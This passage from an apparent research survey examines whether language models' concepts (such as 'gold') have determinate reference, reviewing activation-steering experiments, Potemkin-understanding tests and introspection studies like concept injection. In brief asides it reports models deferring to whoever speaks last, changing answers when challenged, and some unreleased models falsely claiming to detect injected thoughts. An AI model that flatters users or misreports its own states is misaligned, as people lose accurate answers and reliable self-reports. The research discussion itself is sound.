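| Red glass coloured by particles of element 79 | yes | no | no | 70% |
| Pyrite that a prospector calls "gold" | no | yes | yes | 40% |
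| A brassy lump that leaves a greenish-black streak | no | yes | no | 35% |
| A "gold-standard" medical trial | no | no | yes | 10% |
| A lump of coal | no | no | no | 2% |

We can estimate the effect of each property by comparing the four rows that have it with the four that don't. GOLD is active on an average of 85.75 per cent of passages about element 79 and 21.75 per cent of the others, a difference of 64 percentage points. The same calculation gives 22.5 points for looking like gold and 9 points for containing the word. With these figures, GOLD would mainly carry information about the element.

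But "79 protons" might activate GOLD only because the model expects the word "gold" to follow. The researcher should therefore add passages set in the "sunmetal" world described earlier, where "gold" is the word for silver. If GOLD stays active on descriptions of sunmetal and inactive on descriptions of silver, its activity doesn't just reflect the model's expectation of the word. Translations into other languages would also help, as would pictures. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to pictures, so it is unlikely to stand only for the words. But pictures of gold can't show whether GOLD stands for the element or for its appearance.

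The researcher could then take an unfinished story about a yellow lump of sunmetal or pyrite and add the GOLD direction to the activations just before someone hits the lump with a hammer. If the later layers use GOLD to stand for the element, the model should become more likely to write that the lump flattens and less likely to write that it shatters. If they use GOLD for the appearance, adding it should affect what the model writes about colour and shine more than what it writes about the result of the hammer blow. If they use it for the word, "gold" should become more likely even in the world where that is the wrong name. Repeating the test with a random direction of the same size, and with a direction for "yellow", would show whether the effects are specific to GOLD.

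None of the experiments described above ran this test on gold or any other substance. The closest is Nanda and colleagues' comparison of "mine" with "black", which used positions where the two labels apply to different pieces and then checked the result by editing the activations. Williams's proposed experiment on capital cities has a similar design.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether GOLD's activity on passages about the brassy lump is a mistake, because theories of content disagree about that. The test also can't separate gold from whatever a text describes as gold, since every passage is a description. To separate them, the researcher would need a model that also receives measurements from real samples, including samples labelled "gold" that an assay shows to be pyrite.

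## Tests of definitions against use

Researchers can also test a system's concepts without reading its activations, by asking it for a definition and then asking about described cases. The idealised-judgement account relies on the verdicts about cases, and the definition may not fit them. Many philosophers who gave Gettier's verdicts had until then accepted a definition of knowledge that implied the opposite. Students, on the other hand, sometimes memorise a correct definition for an exam but can't apply it to cases. A language model could easily do the same with gold, because its training text repeats the standard definition many times.

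### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models define a concept correctly and then misuse it. They named the failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then writes a verse in which "soft" has to rhyme with "out". When asked, it correctly answers that the two words don't rhyme.

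Exams work for people, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. Let *f* be a function that gives 1 to every definition or example that someone would accept for a concept, and 0 to every other. Let *f*\* be the correct function. A small set of questions *S* is a keystone if this holds for every *f* that a human might have:

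If *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model has Potemkin understanding if its function matches *f*\* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

The researchers used definitions as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2 per cent. To pass, a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet had to give the whole rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. They then set three tasks, counting only the concepts that a model had defined correctly:

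- **Classification.** The model judged whether something was an instance of the concept. The material included poems from competitions held after the models' training, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases.
- **Generation.** The model produced an example under constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
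- **Editing.** The model changed or completed something so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1.

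These failures might occur because a model applies no single concept consistently, or because it has a consistent concept that differs from ours, such as a concept of rhyme that includes words with similar vowels. In the second case, on the idealised-judgement account, the model's verdicts would be correct by the standards of its own concept, and only its definition would be borrowed. To distinguish the two explanations, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the rate at which the two responses disagreed. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, and the overall score was 0.22.

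Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. Their test doesn't establish this, because a model may have a single consistent concept but lack the skill to produce a correct example of it. Someone who draws a bad horse and then sees that it doesn't look like a horse has one concept of a horse and little skill at drawing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test but asks for examples that aren't standard textbook ones, which makes it harder to pass from memory. It still doesn't distinguish a lack of skill from a conflict between concepts.

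In another procedure, a model that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. Its answer or its grade was wrong about 31 per cent of the time. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer. It might have two concepts of a cousin, or it might have miscounted the generations.

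### Criticisms and later versions

The study has no human comparison group. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the contrast with models is weaker than the study suggests. The post has no data on people, and its author expects people to do better than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also simulated a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it predicted later success only a little better.

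Another criticism in the post is that doubling inflates the numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification rates, though, so the post should not have also halved the error rates for generation and editing, which were about 40 per cent. The labels for psychological biases are a further weakness, because a model may understand the sunk cost fallacy and still disagree with an expert about a Reddit post if it interprets the writer's thinking differently.

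*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that the models have real but poorly integrated abilities to define and to apply a concept. It points out that we can't tell from behaviour whether the mechanism needed for a correct answer is missing, present but unused, used wrongly, or used correctly and then overridden by something else. If a model's concept of gold correctly excludes a lump of pyrite, but the model calls it gold because a tendency to agree with the user overrides the concept, the wrong answer isn't evidence against the concept.

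*PotARCin* (2026) avoids some of these problems with a version of the test based on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver infers from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Five models had to state each rule as a program, which a computer could run. The rules were ones the models had just worked out, so they were harder to recite from memory than textbook concepts. The models still gave wrong answers about rules they had programmed correctly. Only 21.1 per cent of these wrong answers on one set of puzzles, and 17.1 per cent on another, agreed with the model's own program. Low agreement is nearly guaranteed, since a correct program should reject a wrong answer. It matters more that the errors occurred at all, because a model that had applied its own program would have avoided most of them.

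A model can also be better at recognising how a term is used than at defining it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when someone had used a technical term in the wrong context, but didn't reliably judge definitions of the term and sometimes rejected correct ones. So a model that gives a bad definition may still be able to use the concept.

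### Can a model state the rule it follows?

A textbook definition describes a public concept, so a model can give one correctly without describing its own use of the word. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, asked models for something closer to a self-description. They showed the models short strings of words labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models labelled new strings and then had to state the rule. Some of the new strings contained a misspelling or a change of case, to check whether a model was following the intended rule or a similar one.

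On the three rules each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly about 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 about 72 per cent. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further until it classified strings almost perfectly by ten of the rules. It stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. After training on correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. Most of this work dates from 2023 and both models are now obsolete, but the result shows that a system can follow a simple rule reliably without being able to state it.

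A correct statement of the rule is harder to interpret, because the prompt that asked for the rule also contained the labelled examples. The model could have been reporting how it had classified the strings itself, or it could have worked out the rule from the examples, as a person could from someone else's labels. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish between the two.

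In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with randomly generated preferences. For example, one character's choices between washing machines might depend heavily on noise and hardly at all on price. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences behind them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight the character gave to each attribute, and compared the answer with the weights they had inferred from the model's choices.

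| Stage of training (32-billion-parameter model) | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of stated with actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Training on choices alone eventually produced accurate descriptions, but only long after the model had learned to choose well. Smaller models from the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. In two of them, the correlation between stated and actual weights ended up negative. Because the preferences were random, the large model is unlikely to have been repeating common sense about washing machines. But the rule was a set of numerical weights on five named attributes, and a concept such as gold may have no rule that is so easy to state.

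### How stable are the verdicts?

Verdicts are better evidence of a concept if they don't depend on how or how often we ask. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 multiple-choice questions about the vocabulary of an invented trading desk and restaurant group, including ordinary words with special meanings that the model hadn't seen. It answered 229 questions wrongly. When asked each of these another ten times, it gave the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them, or 40.6 per cent. A majority vote corrected only 38 per cent of the original errors.

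These answers were wrong by the standards of the invented companies, but many may have been right by the model's own concept, since it was applying a familiar word in the familiar way. That can't explain every case, because 43 per cent of the errors on words that kept their usual meaning also remained after a majority vote. A language model wrote the answer key, but two models that checked a sample of 20 questions supported 18 of its answers. So at least some stable verdicts are probably mistakes.

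Wu and Xiao also asked the model to define each term from its own knowledge and then answer the question with that definition in the prompt. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 69.9 to 70.8 per cent, because 86 answers changed from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. If the model had already been answering in line with its definition, reading that definition should have changed few answers. Some of the changes may have come merely from adding text to the prompt.

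Some newer models are good at following a definition supplied in the prompt. On 1,244 questions that gave a familiar word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, followed the new definition 99.8 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63 per cent of the time. However, this measures how well a model follows instructions, and doesn't show that the model's own definition of gold determines what it calls gold.

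Test results also depend on how we ask the model. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured models' judgements about language both from the probabilities they assigned and by prompting them. Probabilities usually gave higher accuracy. In the languages with the most data, the gap for post-trained models shrank from 22.8 percentage points to 3.8 as the models got larger. In the languages with the least data, it stayed below 5 points, but only because even the probabilities gave accuracy close to chance. A small model's answer to "Is this gold?" may therefore understate what it can distinguish, and a result in one language may not hold in another.

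Reasoning for longer is the nearest thing in practice to idealising a model's judgement. The LessWrong post notes that, in the Potemkin study, models that reason before answering contradicted themselves less. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, scored 0.04 for incoherence, against 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. But R1 did worse on editing, with a failure rate of 0.52 against 0.36, and only somewhat better on classification. We should expect an ideal reasoner to agree with itself, but a model can do that and still misapply the concept.

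### Three models that define gold alike

Suppose three models all define gold as the element with atomic number 79. We describe two unusual samples to them without using the word "gold". One is a metal bead whose atoms each have 79 protons and 119 neutrons, and half of them will turn into mercury within three days. It fits the definition, although it couldn't be made into a lasting ring. The other is a tungsten bar with a thin coating of element 79, which doesn't fit the definition but would fool most buyers. Each prompt also includes a claim by the owner, who says the sample is gold in half of the prompts and fake in the other half. The table gives invented percentages of "gold" verdicts, averaged over twenty wordings.

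| Sample | Owner's claim | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable bead | gold | 99% | 70% | 98% |
| Unstable bead | fake | 98% | 66% | 6% |
| Plated tungsten | gold | 2% | 45% | 95% |
| Plated tungsten | fake | 1% | 41% | 3% |

On average, changing the sample from tungsten to the bead raises the rate of "gold" verdicts by 97 percentage points for model A, 25 for model B and 3 for model C. Changing the owner's claim from "fake" to "gold" raises it by 1, 4 and 92 points, respectively.

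Model A's verdicts are consistent with its definition, which suggests that its concept excludes things that merely look like gold, but not that the definition gives the concept's whole content. We can test this by adding the earlier case in which the metal in everyone's rings has always been a different substance, Z. If model A classifies those rings as not gold, it treats the atomic number as part of what "gold" means. If it classifies them as gold, its definition only states what gold has turned out to be in our world. The definition and the verdict would then appear to conflict, but neither would be a mistake.

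Model C defers to the owner, even though it gives the same definition. It may have a concept that applies to whatever people call gold, or it may agree with whoever is speaking. To tell these apart, we can add a chemist who contradicts the owner and vary which of them speaks last. If model C sides with the chemist every time, it defers to experts, as most people who wear gold do. If it sides with the last speaker, its verdicts are poor evidence about any concept of gold it has.

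Model B is inconsistent. The composition of the sample affects its verdicts, but it classifies plated tungsten as gold more than 40 per cent of the time, whatever the owner says. It may be misapplying a single concept, or switching between a concept of the element and a concept of anything that looks like gold.

### One concept or two

An 18-carat ring makes the difference easier to test. Three-quarters of its metal is element 79 and the rest is mostly silver and copper, and the definition doesn't say how much of an object has to be element 79. Suppose model B calls the ring gold in 52 of 100 prompts, of which 50 are set in a jeweller's shop and 50 in a laboratory. The total could conceal very different patterns:

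| | "Gold" in the shop | "Gold" in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Pattern 2 | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

In pattern 1, the model uses one standard for jewellery and another for chemistry. It may have two concepts, or one concept whose threshold depends on context, like people's concept of "tall". In pattern 2, the setting makes almost no difference, so we should look for another factor that does. If the model outputs "gold" mainly when the description mentions colour before composition, it is making errors, whichever concept of gold it has.

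We can also show the model its two verdicts together. If it keeps both and explains that jewellers and chemists use the word differently, that supports the view that it has two concepts or a flexible standard. If it withdraws one, that verdict was more likely an error. Chatbots tend to change their answers when challenged, so we should challenge "gold" in some conversations and "not gold" in others. If the model withdraws whichever verdict we challenge, its withdrawals are no evidence about whether the ring counts as gold. But if it withdraws the same verdict in both sets of conversations, and does so more often when it has more time to reason, that is some evidence about its ideal verdict.

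Another option is to ask the model to improve its own definition. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models define 20 concepts, such as lying, then repeatedly look for a case that the definition gets wrong and revise the definition to fit it. Evaluators check whether each case shows that the definition is too broad or too narrow. In the gold example, the 18-carat ring might lead a model to add "or an alloy that is mostly this element". If the model then classifies new alloys by the revised definition, the earlier mismatch probably came from an incomplete definition. If it classifies them as inconsistently as before, it has improved only the definition.

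## Self-reports about internal states

We could also skip the definitions and test cases and ask a model what its own word "gold" refers to. It will probably answer, "My word 'gold' refers to gold." If its word refers to the element, this is true, because the last word of the sentence refers to the element too. The same holds if its word refers to anything yellow and shiny. The answer is true on every theory on which the model's words refer at all, so the answer can't help us choose between those theories.

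A more specific answer, such as "My word 'gold' refers only to the element with atomic number 79", could be false, so we would learn more from it. But a model can give this answer by repeating a definition that doesn't match how it uses the word. The answer is good evidence only if something about the model's own concept caused it.

### Burge on self-knowledge

Burge argued in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) that people can know their own thoughts even if externalism is true. The worry is that if the content of my thought depends on whether the rivers around me contain H2O or XYZ, it seems I would need to do some chemistry to find out what I am thinking. Burge's answer is that when I judge "I am thinking that water is wet", my judgement contains the thought it is about, so whatever makes the thought concern H2O makes the judgement concern H2O as well. My double on Twin Earth makes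 a judgement about XYZ, which is also true, and neither of us needs chemistry to get it right.

This kind of self-knowledge is secure but limited. It covers only what a person is thinking as she makes the judgement, not her motives or what she believed last year. It also doesn't let her distinguish thoughts about H2O from thoughts about XYZ. If she moves to Twin Earth without noticing and stays until her word "water" refers to XYZ, she is right whenever she judges that she is thinking about water, but she never notices that the content of her thoughts has changed. Similarly, a developer could train a model further on text from a world where rings are made of the lookalike metal Z. The model would output "'gold' refers to gold" both before and after the training, even if the reference of "gold" had changed.

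Burge's argument works because the thought is part of the judgement about it. A model's sentence "I am thinking about gold" may not contain the thought it reports. The word "gold" may have its ordinary English meaning whatever the internal pattern GOLD stands for, and even if GOLD isn't active. Models learned from human text full of people describing what they think and feel, so a model could produce a convincing report without drawing on the state it describes. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, regards this kind of mimicry as a main reason researchers still disagree about whether models can introspect.

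### Concept injection

An experimenter can use an intervention to find out whether a report depends on an internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called concept injection. For gold, it would work like this:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about gold" and save the activation vector that one layer computes just before the answer begins.
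2. Do the same for many other words and average their vectors.
3. Subtract the average from the vector for gold. The difference is the concept vector.
4. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
5. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to that layer's activations.

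Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words. A report counted as correct only if the model claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept, wrote coherently, and made the claim before it mentioned the concept. The last requirement matters because the injection might make the model write about the concept, and the model could then infer from its own text that a thought had been injected. Another Claude model graded the answers.

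Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests did make such false claims, and models with only pretraining showed no net success. In one odd failure, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

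To check whether the injections merely made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions, and the rate of "yes" answers didn't increase. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors for the model to detect any of them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. But the result depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

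Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer only because its training taught it to is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
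3. **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the network, and not by way of text the model has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". It has named the concept, but it may not have recognised anything about its own state before doing so.

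Lindsey injects a concept into a model's activations and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" This is a good test of grounding, which requires the model's report to depend causally on its internal state. A detection counts only if the model reports it before naming the concept. This rule supports internality, because the model can't have inferred the injection from its own earlier output. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, that the model internally represents its own state before reporting it. Naming the concept wouldn't answer the question, so a correct "yes" suggests an extra step in which the model registers the concept's presence.

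The accuracy criterion is the one that bears on reference, but the experiment assumes what the vector refers to instead of testing it. It counts a report as accurate if the model names the word that the experimenter used to make the vector. A model that says "gold" is therefore right whether the vector stands for the element, for anything that looks like gold, or for the word itself. Asking the model whether the injected thought was about a kind of thing that includes pyrite might not tell us which, because the model could answer from what it has learned about minerals rather than from the vector.

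### Detecting an earlier injection

Lindsey continued the injection while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed an earlier exchange, and stopped injecting it before asking the model about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only from the stored results of that earlier processing.

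When researchers simply asked a model whether they had injected a concept, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. After they added a document to the prompt explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probability was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. The signal was far stronger in some of the network's later layers but weakened in the last few. A model can therefore carry information about a change to its states and still answer "no" when asked about it.

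They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, it chose "programming" correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. Noise alone couldn't produce this result, but the model may not have recognised an injected thought. A lingering trace of the concept could also have made the matching item on the list a more likely choice.

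The results depended heavily on the prompt. The model did about as well when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had changed its weights. It was most accurate, at 84 per cent, when the prompt combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. A success rate of 20 or 40 per cent therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, and we can't treat it as a general measure of how accurately the model reports its internal states.

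### The components behind a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how an injected concept leads to a report in three open models. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers either injected a concept at one word or injected nothing, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". On average, the models chose the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, whereas guessing among the ten words would be right 10 per cent of the time. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without one. The researchers had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the figures for ordinary concepts would probably be lower.

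They then looked at attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change at all. Resetting these heads' outputs to their normal values made the model more likely to answer "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which word the model chose. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, the model often chose that word. When they combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually chose the second word.

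This is the clearest evidence that an internal change can cause a report by an identifiable route. But the report is about where the change occurred, and the right answer would be the same for a concept of gold as for a concept of pyrite. The gate and router heads therefore aren't evidence that the model can report what a state represents.

### Numeric ratings

Injected concepts are artificial, and a model might report naturally arising states better or worse than injected ones. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight models in 100 conversations each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with readings from probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, taken before and after asking. The question and answer didn't stay in the conversation, so one rating couldn't influence the next.

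| | Probe read before the question | Probe read after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when the probe score rises by one standard deviation (averages for the four states) | 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations | 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the probe explains, where the link was positive and significant | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The question changed what the probe measured by a median of about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response changed it by just as much. So the rating mainly reflected the state after the question, while the person asking presumably wanted to know about the state before it.

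When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations along the direction for a state, the model's rating of that state moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was linked more strongly to the probe for that state than to any other probe in only 9 of the 32. In one Llama model, the rating of wellbeing followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for wellbeing. A report can therefore depend on an internal state and still mislabel it. Some of the probes may also be mislabelled, although Martorell and Bianchi checked that pushing along each direction changed the tone of the model's writing in the right way.

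### Do models have privileged access?

People usually know what they are thinking in a way that others don't. Binder and colleagues argued in *Looking Inward* (2024) that language models have some privileged access of this kind. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information about that behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did.

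Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The two results are compatible, because only Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves. But the second result is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask an ordinary chatbot how it uses the word "gold", because a similar model trained on much the same text might describe the chatbot's usage just as well.

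*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for any test of introspection. First, the test must require privileged access, so nobody should be able to get the right answers from the input alone. Second, it must show that the model has a separate representation of its own state, and that the report comes from this representation.

Singh and colleagues found that one well-known type of test fails the first demand. Ji-An and colleagues had labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, apparently by consulting its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial word vectors, before the network had processed them in context, and these did at least as well. With labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy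 fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

Concept injection meets the first demand, because the text is the same with and without an injection. To examine the second, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on normal trials, but both often reported an injection in the gaslight condition too. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text instead, they couldn't reliably tell injection trials from gaslight trials. They may only have detected that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

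Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. Lindsey's criteria concern whether the report depends on the internal change in the right way. Singh and colleagues require more than this. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable and have an internal cause, but the program wouldn't represent anything about its own states.

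Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions:

| Source | What a model must do to count as introspecting |
|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information |
| Song and colleagues, in a later paper | Report on itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less |
| Lindsey | Describe a state accurately, because of that state, by an internal route and through a representation of being in it |
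| Singh and colleagues | Use information that the input doesn't supply, and report from a separate representation of the state |

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could meet their standard for introspection by simulating its response to a prompt and reading off the result. Singh and colleagues accept that this involves privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. They use a stronger sense of introspection, but don't accuse Lindsey of claiming that models introspect in that sense.

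Whether a report depends on the *content* of a state matters more for the question of reference. Lederman and Mahowald argue in a 2026 paper, which Singh and colleagues discuss, that models can detect an injection but can't identify the injected concept. If they are right, we couldn't learn anything about what a state stands for from even a well-grounded report that something has changed. Their claim probably doesn't hold for all models, since Lindsey found that models named some concepts correctly, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. But those models identified a concept by its ordinary label, which doesn't show whether GOLD applies to pyrite.

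### Verbalisable representations

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a possible link between internal states and reports. Their work, which Anthropic published in July, looks for the parts of an activation vector that a model is ready to put into words. They call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same token or a later one, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

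*J*(layer) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, position *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*

Here *h* is an activation vector. Combining *J* with the network's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "gold" would, on average, make the model more likely to produce "gold" now or later. The average captures what the model is generally disposed to produce, rather than only what it is about to produce in one context.

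When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. To see how much of a concept vector matters for such reports, they made vectors much as Lindsey did and split each into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

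The part of a model's internal state that drives its reports may not drive the rest of its behaviour. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. A model's reports about gold might similarly reflect a small part of its state, while another part determines how it continues a story about a brassy lump. The reports could then depend on an internal state, as Lindsey requires, and still be a poor guide to the state that drives most of the model's behaviour.

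Asking a question can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens when they asked which part of speech would come next, but not when they asked for the next word, even though the model supplied an adjective. The model used the property in both cases, but made it available for a report only when the question required one. This might partly explain why the ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study reflected the state after the question.

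The lens is less helpful for working out what a concept refers to, because it labels every direction with a token. In a separate commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that "dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have their own direction, although the model may use a single concept of a dog. If the lens shows "gold", we know that the model is ready to produce that word, but we don't know what the state behind it stands for.

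This work provides some evidence of the separate representation that Singh and colleagues ask for. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "orange" and also words such as "thoughts" and "imagine". The model may have represented the fact that it was thinking about fruit, or only what the instruction had told it to do.

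### When a model says it is in pain

If a model outputs "I am in pain", we can ask three separate questions: what "pain" refers to, whether the report depends on some state of the model, and whether that state is pain.

On theories that let a model inherit the reference of its words, "pain" means what it means when people use it. If a model says "I am in pain", the sentence is then false unless the speaker has the kind of feeling that people call pain. Alternatively, the model's "pain" might refer to whatever internal state leads it to use the word. The sentence would then be very hard to get wrong, but it would no longer imply that anything was suffering. It is also unclear whether "I" refers to the network, one conversation or the character that the model is playing.

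Kripke pointed out that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, whereas something can look like gold without being gold. Chemists could discover what gold is and correct people who went by its appearance. If a researcher finds a state in a model that resembles human pain in its causes and effects, that doesn't show how the state feels, or whether it feels like anything. Functionalists would disagree, because they hold that a state is pain if it has the right causes and effects.

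Having a concept of pain is different from being in pain. Suppose a researcher makes a concept vector from the prompt "Tell me about pain" and injects it into a model, which then reports pain. The vector captures what happens in the network when pain is the topic. At best, the model has detected that its concept of pain is active, much as someone reading about toothache can tell that they are thinking about pain. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues observe that thinking that something is bad doesn't itself feel bad. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body that could send it pain signals.

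To test whether reports of pain track a state, researchers would therefore have to identify the state without relying on the word "pain". Suppose they find a state, N, that arises when a model keeps failing at a task, disrupts its other work, and makes it give up rewards to escape the situation. They could then vary N and the topic of conversation separately, and ask the model each time whether it is in pain. The table shows which answers to expect if the reports depend on N, on whether the topic is pain, or on anything unusual in the activations.

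| Condition | If reports follow N | If reports follow the topic | If reports follow anything unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| N raised artificially, neutral text | yes | no | yes |
| N unchanged, text about a patient's pain | no | yes | no |
| N unchanged, "pain" vector injected | no | yes | yes |
| N unchanged, "bread" vector injected | no | no | yes |

The researchers should also ask the model how someone else feels, such as the user. Martorell and Bianchi found that a model's ratings changed little when they asked how the user seemed instead of how the model felt. If raising N makes the model report that the user is in pain too, its reports aren't specifically about itself. Because asking about a state can change it, the researchers would also need to measure N before and after asking.

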